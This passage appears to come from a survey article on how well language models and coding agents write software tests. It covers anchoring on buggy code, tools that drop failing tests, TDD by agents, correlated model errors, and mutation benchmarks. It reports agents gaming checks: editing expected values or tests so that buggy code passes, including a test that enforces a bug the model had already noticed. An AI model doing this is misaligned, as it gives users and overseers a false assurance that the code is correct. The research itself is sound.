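|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 points | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 points | 7.9 points |

Once a model had the code, it made little use of the description. Test suites written from both detected only 1.9 points more faults than suites written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. An agent that has just written a function normally has both, so the description offers little protection.

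Prompting the models to reason more did not close the gap either. The researchers had them summarise the code first, reason through the expected behaviour step by step, or question their own tests after writing them. When the models could see the code, the fault detection rate with each of these methods was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone.

Konstantinou and colleagues then ruled out two other explanations, the number of tests and line coverage. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up with 7,789 tests when it reviewed its own tests and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. GPT-4.1-mini's suites covered 98% of the lines with or without the code in view, although their detection rates differed by 18 points.

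The most telling check was whether a test made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, even if the test did not detect the fault. Suites written from the description alone often triggered such differences least, yet they detected the most faults. The other suites must therefore have triggered many faults but specified the wrong expected results. Anchoring should produce this pattern, although the researchers inferred it from these rates and did not inspect the expected values.

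The advantage also held when the descriptions were poor. On MBPP, the researchers removed details from the descriptions or made the wording vaguer. Suites written from these weaker descriptions still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than suites written from the full description and the code.

The models were mostly small and cheap, the exercises were short, and the selection favoured hard-to-find faults. The 14% and 25% therefore don't predict how a leading model would do on an ordinary mistake. The difference between them is better evidence because it appeared in all five models, including the two that reasoned before answering.

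Even a 25% detection rate is low. Hiding the code would help the tests catch about 11 more of every 100 such faults, but 75 would still go undetected. Some of those 75 are probably misreadings that the tests share with the code, because a model had already made each mistake from the same description. Others were missed because no test used an input that triggers the fault. Finding such an input is only part of the difficulty. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received both inputs that trigger the faults and a written account of the intended behaviour, but their corrected suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults.

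### Taking the code away

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied anchoring on real faults. They used 318 Java methods (functions) from 17 open-source projects, each in a faulty and a corrected version. Eleven models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, wrote tests for these methods.

One of the methods checks whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and the method should ignore the difference. The faulty version treated "abc" stored in one kind as different from "abc" stored in another. A model that read this code wrote a test that expected the same wrong result.

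The researchers ran every test on both versions of its method, so they could count fault-enforcing and fault-revealing tests directly:

| What the model saw | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

When the models could see the faulty code, they wrote more tests that required the faulty behavior than tests that exposed it. The percentages are small because most tests of a method never exercise the fault. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the corrected code, so they failed to detect the fault but weren't wrong.

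The earlier study *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that tests written from incorrect code were less often correct, covered less of the code and caught fewer faults. According to Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, however, its measure of how far code misleads a model counted every test that passed on the faulty version, even though most of those tests were harmless.

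The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from corrected code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share of the suite, which is the fairer figure because some models write more tests. The models that reasoned before answering had a higher share of fault-enforcing tests than the others, 4.6% against 2.9%. A model that is good at working out what code does may also be good at copying the code's mistakes into its tests. All eleven models are more than a year old, though, and the correlation may not hold for newer ones.

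The researchers also measured the models' preference for a given test, using three models with downloadable weights. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The score of a test T, given code C, is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here |T| is the number of tokens in the test and tᵢ is the i-th token. For DeepSeek-V3, fault-enforcing tests scored −1.21 on average after the faulty code and −1.31 after the corrected code, so each token was about 10% more likely after the faulty code. Fault-revealing tests scored −1.30 after the faulty code and −1.23 after the corrected code. The three models scored only tests written by other developers' models, so the differences don't just reflect a preference for their own style.

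In practice nobody has the corrected code when writing the tests. The proposed remedy therefore uses only the faulty version. A model first reads the method and writes a short description of what it should do. A second prompt then asks for tests from that description and the surrounding code, without the body of the method. The researchers compared this with other ways of changing the prompt:

| What the model saw | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
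|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| The description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| A description written after looking for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Adding the description but keeping the code barely helped, as in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. Removing the code without replacing it made the models guess, and only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the method. The remedy worked only when the description replaced the code. The best version asked the model to look for logical errors and missing checks before describing the method. With it, the average model found the fault in 87 of the 318 methods, up from 45.

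This still leaves most of the faults undetected, partly because a description based on faulty code can repeat the fault. The researchers checked all 318 descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forty-eight repeated the fault, and these accounted for more than half of the methods with fault-enforcing tests. Another 198 described the correct behaviour, but the tests written from them found the fault in only 80 cases. A correct description helps a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that any test will try an input that exposes the fault.

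The remedy also depends on the model inferring what the code was meant to do. For a widely used library, method names and general programming knowledge often make this possible. At the shop, a model that reads `total > 50` has no evidence that the manager said "50 or more". It would probably describe a function that gives free shipping to orders over 50, and the tests would repeat the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that models may lack the knowledge to infer the intended behaviour of specialised or private software. In those cases, the description has to come from the original rule or from somebody who knows it.

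### Tools that discard failing tests

Some test-writing tools make the problem worse by keeping a new test only if it passes on the current code. This filter suits tests meant to detect later changes, but it discards any test that fails because the code is already wrong. It would delete the 18 of author A's 100 tests that fail, including all 9 that catch a fault.

In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) tried three tools on 287 faulty programs written by students in an introductory Python course. GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent and CoverUp, which both used GPT-4o, ran their tests, rejected or tried to repair those that failed, and aimed for higher coverage. The researchers recovered the rejected tests and also ran them on a correct solution.

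CoverAgent threw away 470 results that correctly exposed a fault, and CoverUp threw away 400. Of the suites they kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one, compared with only 4% of Copilot's suites. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 of the programs.

However, Copilot did show some anchoring. When the researchers gave it a function called `find_sum` that added 1 to every sum, it wrote a test expecting 0 + 0 to equal 1. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) had found the same tendency across 24 Java projects, where the results the models expected mainly matched what the code did rather than what it should do.

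The filter can hide real faults. For more than three years, the mathematics library SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. When the researchers ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on that version, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1, and nothing in the remaining suite showed that any were missing.

These tools date from 2024, but an agent can produce the same result without a built-in filter. When one of its tests fails, it has to decide whether the code or the expected value is wrong, and changing the expected value is often easier. Agents' records show that they sometimes decide to keep a wrong expected value. The fault can then persist through later changes because the test passes with the fault in place.

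An agent that runs its own tests can still produce wrong code. In *EGSS* (2026), an agent attempted 500 programming tasks. In 440 of them, it wrote tests, ran them and revised its code in response, but the final code was wrong in 157 of these runs (36%). This figure doesn't separate errors caused by anchoring from those caused by misreadings or by inputs the agent never tried.

A tool could instead keep the failing tests and show them to someone who knows the specification. In Mathews and Nagappan's figures, 63% of the failing results that CoverUp rejected exposed a real fault, so reviewing them would mostly have been worthwhile. For CoverAgent, the share was only 27%, because most of its rejected tests also failed on the correct solution. A reviewer would have had to check nearly four CoverAgent failures to find one fault, and might soon have stopped checking and deleted the rest.

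## Does it help if the model writes the tests first, or a second model writes them?

Writing tests by hand takes time, and so does checking the failing tests that some tools discard. A team can save much of that time by telling the agent to write each test before the code, as Willison recommends, or by having another model write the tests. Either approach could replace a human author if it kept the same mistake from ending up in both the code and the tests.

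### Tests first, in the same session

For *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build 18 small programs for three tasks: a checker for medical appointment codes, a tool that turns raw records into a report, and a loyalty scheme much like the shop's. Sonnet wrote ten of them with TDD instructions and six without. For the other two, it wrote the tests first but skipped TDD's small steps. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the results without being told how Sonnet had produced them.

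| Task | Mutation score, no TDD | Mutation score, TDD | Tests, no TDD | Tests, TDD | Tokens used with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment codes | 90–92% | 93–94% | 58–61 | 20–21 | 8.5 times as many |
| Report tool | 84–90% | 77–90% | 75–107 | 25–51 | 3.0 times as many |
| Loyalty scheme | 87–89% | 85–86% | 69–74 | 21–22 | 4.9 times as many |

The TDD sessions produced far fewer tests but had similar mutation scores, so neither approach's tests were clearly better at catching later changes. The token counts overstate the extra cost because they include the whole session every time the agent rereads it, and rereading costs much less than processing new text.

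In four of its five comparisons, Opus ranked a program written without TDD first. This is only weak evidence against TDD because Opus's rankings were inconsistent. Two of the report tools appeared in three comparisons, and Opus ranked them in one order in the first comparison and in the opposite order in the other two.

When Opus read the session logs, it suggested a reason for its preference. Agents without TDD planned the whole design, including unusual cases, before they wrote anything. TDD agents took one requirement at a time and seldom revisited earlier decisions, so their programs lacked any behaviour they hadn't thought to test. Two of the TDD report tools, for example, crashed on badly formed records.

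Writing the test first didn't keep mistakes out of the tests either. One TDD report tool added a number of employees to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required this. Opus found a version of this mistake in four of the ten report tools, some built with TDD and some without. Some TDD tests ran the program's own code to work out the expected answer, so they could hardly fail.

### A larger trial

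The programmer Dan Luu made a much larger comparison in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026). Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement the compression format Zstd in the language Rust. Luu had used the task before, giving agents the published specification but no access to the internet or the tests. This time Luu compared 30 conditions. One prompt had no added advice, 25 added a line such as "Use test-driven development" or the name of a testing tool, and the other four conditions used longer sets of testing instructions.

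Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and the score was the share of programs that passed every hidden test. The prompt with no added advice scored well above average and came 9th of the 30, while TDD came 24th. Luu warns against reading much into the exact order, in which "Make no mistakes", a prompt Luu included as a joke, finished slightly above no advice. Results were similar on a second task, the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per condition.

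Agents without advice still wrote ordinary tests, so Luu was comparing ways of testing rather than testing versus no testing. Agents told to use TDD often didn't follow the instruction. Only 67 of the 160 TDD runs had a failing test before the agent wrote much of the code, compared with none of the 160 runs without advice. The poor result is therefore better evidence about the instruction than about what TDD could do if agents followed it.

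The TDD agents wrote about twice as many tests as agents without advice, but the tests often missed the hard cases. For example, Zstd can split its data into four streams, which a faulty program may mix up. TDD agents were more likely to test this feature with four identical streams, which give the right result in any order. Agents in general made a similar mistake with data that Zstd reads backwards. They tested it on a sequence that was the same in both directions, so a program that wrongly read it forwards would still pass.

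Luu quotes a possible explanation from the programmer Yossi Kreinin. Someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which parts will be difficult, so they are less likely to aim tests at those parts. This is a disadvantage of hiding the code from the test's author, and a team has to weigh it against the danger of anchoring.

Other named techniques worked little better, because agents used them superficially. Agents asked to do mutation testing rarely did any. In 63 of the 160 runs where agents were told to use QuickCheck, a tool that tests general rules on random inputs, they checked only one rule.

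### What happens with more tests or fewer?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In the first 3,000, six models could decide whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and created new test files for only 2.4% of the issues. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created new test files for 97.6%.

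This comparison alone can't show whether the tests helped, since a stronger model may need them less. Difficult issues also lead to more testing. Agents ran their own test files 6.5 times on average when they failed to solve an issue and 4.8 times when they succeeded. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the 500 issues with four of the models, telling two of them to write new tests and the other two not to:

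| Model | New instruction | Issues on which it complied and had not before | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 75% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The reduction in tokens read was clearer, at 49% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 33% for DeepSeek when they were told not to write tests.

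The experiment can't establish that an agent's tests are useless. Chen and colleagues varied whether an agent added new test files to projects that already had test suites written by people. Under either instruction, the agents could run those suites, and they could also try out a line of code without saving it in a test file.

Many of those files did little testing anyway. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only 5 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand a fault, but it doesn't make the test fail when the value is wrong.

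The results also don't rule out a real loss. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from 32 fewer solved issues to 6 more. GPT-5.2's totals were identical, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Each model attempted each issue once per instruction, so luck could explain much of this.

Finally, the benchmark ends once the issue has a fix. A test that made no difference to the fix could still catch a fault when somebody changes the code a year later, but the number of issues solved doesn't measure that benefit.

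### Order is not separation

These results seem to conflict with those of Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that tests written from the task description alone caught more faults than tests written in the same session as the faulty code. They call the better arrangement a "test-driven workflow", but its advantage came from a fresh session that contained only the description. The model would have received the same text if someone had requested the tests after the code was written, so writing the tests first doesn't explain the advantage.

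An agent that follows TDD in one session has no such separation. Suppose the shop's agent again assumes that discounts don't count. It writes a test in which an order of 52 with a discount of 4 ships free. The test fails because there is no code yet, the agent writes the code, and the test passes. The agent has followed every step of TDD, but the shop still ships an order that comes to 48 for free.

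From the second test on, the agent writes each test with the code for the earlier ones already in the session, so it can anchor on that code as well as on its own earlier reading of the rule.

The studies also measured different things. Konstantinou and colleagues used only faulty programs. The other experiments mainly judged the finished programs, many of which would have been correct whichever tests were used, so a better test suite could not have improved them.

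*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote engineering simulations and checked their own work in the same session, but still submitted wrong programs. In 71 of these failures, or 28.5%, the code and the agent's reference calculations shared an assumption or error. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material's property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. The most common problems, however, were checks that left out relevant cases or tested only general consistency. A fresh session writing the tests would therefore need to be more thorough as well as more independent.

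Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found some evidence that having a separate verifier write the tests helps. They planted 46 faults in three programs that keep track of earlier requests, then compared the builder's own tests with those of a verifier in a fresh session. The verifier's tests caught more of the faults, by a margin too large to put down to chance. The builder had failed to test some of the ways in which features interact, but it had not misread anything, since its programs were correct. The verifier occasionally expected a wrong result, so a person would still have to look into its failing tests.

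Prompting does not reliably produce this separation. Luu's own set of instructions, which scored highest of the 30, told agents to work out risky results again in a fresh session, but the agents almost never did. None of the agents that Luu told to compare different implementations wrote a second complete program, and where a comparison might have exposed a bug, they wrote the same bug twice. A team that wants separate sessions has to start them itself and control what each one can read.

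### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

A fresh session still uses the same model, which may misread the rule the same way again. The obvious next step is to use a second model, but its value depends on how often two authors working independently are wrong about the same thing.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the classic evidence on this question, used 27 missile-launch programs written by students. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted how often two or more failed on the same input.

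To see whether that number was surprising, they needed to know what chance would produce. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs, and failures are independent, then the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails on a given input are:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = the sum, over every program i, of pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) for all the other programs j

If P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, the probability that at least two fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Knight and Leveson multiplied this by a million to get the expected number of shared failures. The observed number was far higher. According to Ron and colleagues, a later analysis by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

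The programmers could make mistakes on the same inputs without copying from each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of the shop's orders are difficult, and each of two authors gets a random 10% of those wrong and all other orders right. Each author is then wrong on 1 order in 1,000. If their errors were spread independently across all orders, both would be wrong on 1 in a million. Because the errors fall only on the difficult orders, both are wrong on 10% of 10% of 1%, which is 1 in 10,000, or a hundred times as often. An unclear rule increases the overlap further, because both authors may misread it in the same way.

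### How alike are the errors of different models?

Models learn from much of the same text, so they have more in common than students at two universities do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were individually more accurate. The evidence came mostly from multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). With four options, random errors would match about 33% of the time.

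The finding about accurate models is discouraging because it suggests that models' errors overlap more as they improve. The evidence from code is more mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger of their 12 models failed in ways less similar to other models. They suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear which pattern they would follow.

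Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment and found that changing the coding tool often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Still, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. This drop slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one poor program caused more than half of all the failures, and two better partners could outvote it. Voting could not correct errors that at least two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

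Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement voting achieved. If failures had been independent, it would have achieved all of it:

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helped, but gave less than half of the possible improvement. Adding two more programs brought no further improvement.

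A test can expose a fault even if only the test's author is right, whereas a vote requires a majority to be right. But the author has to be right about the case that the code gets wrong, and models tend to get the same cases wrong.

### Tests from a second model

The few studies that directly compare same-model and cross-model checks show little advantage for a second model. In Sion and April's study, a verifier from another provider caught no more faults than one from the same provider. However, the researchers had planted those faults, and the builder had not misread anything. The study therefore did not test the main reason to use a second model, which is that it might avoid the builder's misreadings.

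*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied mistakes that models had actually made. Models repaired programs after a software library had changed, and each model also wrote tests without seeing the repairs. The study then checked every model's repairs against every model's tests. On average, 16.1% of attempts ended in a wrong repair that passed tests from the same model, compared with 18.7% for tests from another model. This gives no sign that a model's tests are especially likely to miss its own errors, at least when it writes them without seeing the code.

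The test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of the 73 tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so for 30. A team that chose a weaker model for its independence could easily end up with worse tests.

Song's experiment on review suggests the same. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and documentation, which contained 150 planted errors. Reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than reviews by Opus in a fresh session, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Opus. But the reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 43%.

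The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing different models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin, so the percentages are rough.

None of this means that one model's fresh session is a dependable judge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The study ran the suites on a correct program by a person and on wrong programs by the same model:

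| Model | Suites that accepted the correct program | Suites that rejected the model's own wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

Claude Fable 5's suites rarely rejected its own wrong programs. This could be because the model misread the task the same way in its tests and its code, or because its suites were lenient, as they were also the most likely to accept the correct program. The 13% comes from only seven projects, with a plausible range of 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites rejected wrong programs much more often, but most of them also rejected the correct program. A failing test from any of these models was therefore poor evidence that the code was wrong.

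A test failure can still be useful if it prompts somebody to check what the rule should be. In Sion and April's study, the verifier also flagged ambiguities in the specification. If the shop's code gives free shipping to the order of 52 with a discount of 4, and a test from a fresh session requires a fee, the manager can say which is right. But if both sessions overlook the discount, the test passes and nobody knows to ask the manager.

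## How strong are the test suites that models write?

Most of the experiments so far asked whether a model's tests could catch a particular fault in a small program. A team that leaves testing to an agent also needs to know how good the whole suite is. Two studies from late 2026 measured this, and their results seem to disagree. In one, suites written by Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the planted faults, a measure called the mutation score. In the other, its suites scored 81.8%, while human-written suites for the same projects scored 62.5%.

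### Tests written from a specification

The lower score comes from *TestSuiteBench*, published in October 2026. Egashira and colleagues asked agents to write a complete test suite for an application from its written specification, without access to the code or the running program. The 165 applications are open-source command-line tools, such as the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. A typical one has about 7,000 lines of code, a 5,600-word specification and 679 reference tests.

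Egashira and colleagues wanted each mutant to break one requirement and leave everything else working, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol make them in several steps:

1. For each section of the specification, the researchers picked up to six reference tests, preferring tests that few other sections shared.
2. For each of these tests, an agent edited the application's code so that it broke the requirement behind the test and the test failed.
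3. The researchers kept the three best mutants per section, meaning those that failed the intended test and as few others as possible.
4. An agent narrowed the remaining faults further.
5. The researchers dropped any mutant that its intended test did not catch, or that more than 20% of the other tests caught.

This left an average of 74 mutants per application. On 73% of them, exactly one reference test fails.

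An agent can meet these conditions with a useless mutant. One reference test adds three domains to a list kept by the tool hostctl. Without further instructions, the agent made a mutant that failed only on the three domain names in that test, which nobody else would think to try. The researchers then told it to break the underlying rule instead, and the new mutant kept only the first of the three domains, whatever their names.

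Six models wrote suites for all 165 applications. In separate runs, they also built each application from the same specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the result:

| Model | Validity rate | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by its own programs | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
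| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The better models' tests were nearly all correct but missed many faults. If a team ran Claude Opus 5's suite on a working application, about 96% of the tests would pass, but the team couldn't tell from that result how much the suite leaves out.

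Egashira and colleagues conclude that "agents can build software they cannot verify". But 91.8% is a share of tests passed and 55.5% is a share of planted faults caught, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. And because GPT-5.6 Sol planted the faults in other people's programs, the mutation score doesn't measure how many of the faults in an agent's own program its tests would find.

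### What the tests leave out

One of the applications, ast-grep, searches code for patterns. Its specification says that the search command accepts several files. In one mutant, the command searches the first file and ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 caught this fault with a test that searches two files. GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested the command with only one file.

This example also suggests why building can be easier than testing. A programmer who writes a loop over all the files in a command handles any number of files without thinking about each case, but a test suite covers a second file only if its author thought to try one. Egashira and colleagues found that the tests commonly covered a feature's main use but left out edge cases and combinations of inputs. SpecBench found a similar weakness in agents' code, which handled single features but failed when hidden tests combined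 them.

Some tests used the right input but checked too little. The same application can generate scripts that complete half-typed commands in several command-line shells, including Zsh and Elvish. One mutant generates the Zsh script when the user asks for the Elvish one. Claude Opus 5 tested the Elvish script, but its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

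Uncertainty about the right results was not why the models missed these faults. The researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program while it wrote its tests, so it could look up any answer. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The model could use the program to find out what happens with two files, but only if it thought to try that case.

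GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at low reasoning effort to 46.5% at the highest, which cost about five times as much. Longer suites tended to score higher. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Sol wrote 80% fewer. For 33 of the 165 applications, Claude made its own mutants to check its tests without being told to.

Combining the models' test suites added little. Together, the suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 59% of the 12,130 mutants, against 54% for Claude's alone. Given their separate scores, they would have caught about 82% if their misses had been unrelated. A team that adds the other two models' tests to Claude's can therefore expect to find only a few more faults.

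### How far to trust the 55.5%

An agent wrote the reference suites for an earlier benchmark, ProgramBench, based on each project's own tests and on what the program did when it ran. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the specifications from those suites, and agents revised the specifications until they caused few errors in trial runs. The specifications therefore describe exactly what the reference tests check, which helps explain why the agents' own programs passed so many of those tests. It also means that any fault in the original program may have become a requirement in its specification.

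Few real projects have such thorough specifications. When the researchers replaced the specifications for 30 of the applications with the developers' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, partly because it wrote 40% fewer tests. A team with ordinary documentation could therefore do much worse than the main results suggest.

On the other hand, the mutants may be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. The researchers chose them because very few reference tests failed on them, whereas a typical programming mistake might cause many tests to fail. The mutants also cover only a sample of the requirements, although this shouldn't favour any model, since none had information about which requirements were included.

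The reference suites score 100% because the researchers dropped every mutant that the intended reference test did not catch. The benchmark has no score for suites that people wrote unaided, so we can't use it to judge whether a careful tester would beat 55.5%. It also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tests written for existing code

The study with the higher scores does have a human baseline. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) collected 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, each with a working test suite. They deleted the tests and asked three coding agents to write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The agents could read all the code and run their tests as they worked. They could not change the projects'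 code, and they had to stop once the whole suite passed.

The researchers then made up to 120 mutants of each project by mechanical edits, such as flipping a comparison, swapping plus and minus, or adding one to a number. The agents' suites caught more of these mutants than the original human suites did:

| Project size | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 lines | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
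| 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| All projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |

On average, the agents led the human suites by about 18 percentage points on the smallest projects and 8 on the largest. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that agents' tests get worse faster than people's as projects grow. That is clearly true of Codex, which lost 29 points between the smallest and largest projects, and of Cursor, which lost 20. But Claude Code lost 11, about the same as the human suites.

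The agents also scored 14 to 16 points lower in C++ than in Python. People scored 17 points lower, so the agents' lead was no smaller in C++.

Some of the lead came from the number of tests, since Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as people had. Each of its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human test. When the researchers replaced every function with one that did nothing, 13.5% of Claude Code's tests and 10.7% of the human tests still passed, so those tests could have checked very little.

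The volume of tests can't fully explain Codex's higher scores, though. On the smallest projects, Codex wrote an average of 32 tests and 317 lines of test code, while people had written 37 tests and 299 lines. Codex still scored 83.7% to their 67.4%. Its tests were also efficient, covering an average of 11.6 lines each.

Another possible reason is that the agents' suites covered more edge cases. A judge model, Kimi K3, listed the important edge cases for each project and checked which of them each suite tried. The human suites covered 46% of these cases, and the agents' suites covered between 72% and 89%. Because a model drew up the list, the list may favour the kinds of cases that models tend to test.

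The human suites were also a modest standard to beat. They came from projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and their developers had not tried to catch as many mutants as possible. Pasternak and colleagues point out that large companies often have more mature suites. The audits of SWE-bench Verified showed that human suites can also contain loose and narrow tests.

### When the code is wrong

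Pasternak and colleagues examined the records of 675 runs on 225 of the projects to see how GPT-5.6 Sol had written its tests. In one run, the model noticed that geometer, a geometry library, calculates a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr², and in its reasoning it called this a "known issue". It then wrote a test requiring a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π, twice the true area. The model could not correct the library, and its suite had to pass, but it could have left that check out.

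In another run, a function was supposed to reject missing inputs with a clear error message. The model's test for that message failed because the program crashed on a calculation before producing it. The model then changed the test to expect the crash.

The researchers found problems of this kind in 75 of the 675 runs, or 11.1%. They counted tests that enforced an error the model had recognised, tests that accepted whatever output bad input produced, and tests that the model had weakened until they no longer checked the intended behaviour. The figure is a share of whole suites, so the share of individual tests is much smaller. But the researchers relied on evidence in the model's records, so they could easily have overlooked a wrong result that the model copied without noticing. They had no comparable records for Claude Code or Cursor.

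Other habits made suites less thorough. In 15.3% of the runs, the model left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested. In 55.7%, it never measured coverage, so its results showed that the tests passed but not which parts of the code they missed.

The researchers then wrote a prompt to discourage these habits. In it, they told the model to list all the source files before choosing what to test, take expected results from a stated rule or an independent calculation, and measure coverage once the suite passed. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6% and line coverage from 92.2% to 96.4%. These are small gains from a single run per project. The mutation score also doesn't show whether the model stopped copying errors, since the test of the circle's area would count as good by that measure.

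### Translating tests between languages

A company that moves a program to another programming language would like to reuse the program's tests, because people chose the expected results in them.

Pasternak and colleagues tried this with 50 C++ projects that they had translated into Rust. They gave the agents the C++ code, its human-written tests, and the Rust code, and told them to translate every test as faithfully as possible.

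| | Human tests in C++ | Claude Code's translation | Cursor's translation | Codex's translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 55.9% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 48.9% |
| Line coverage | 74.7% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| Edge cases covered | 34.0% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 28.7% |

The average scores fell only slightly, but the results varied widely between projects. In 55% of the projects, the translated suite caught fewer mutants than the original. In the worst case, all three agents' translations lost nearly 70% of the original's score. Part of the difference may come from the mutants, which can't be identical in two languages.

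The agents nearly always scored higher when they ignored the old tests and wrote a new suite from the Rust code. But such a suite would be a poor substitute for the old tests for a company checking a translation. If the translation introduced a fault, tests based on the Rust code could easily pass, while a faithful copy of the old test would fail.

The instructions made it harder to keep such failures, because the final suite had to pass and agents could skip a test if the Rust program behaved differently from the C++ one. A company would most want to find those differences, so it would do better to have the agent translate every test and report the failures.

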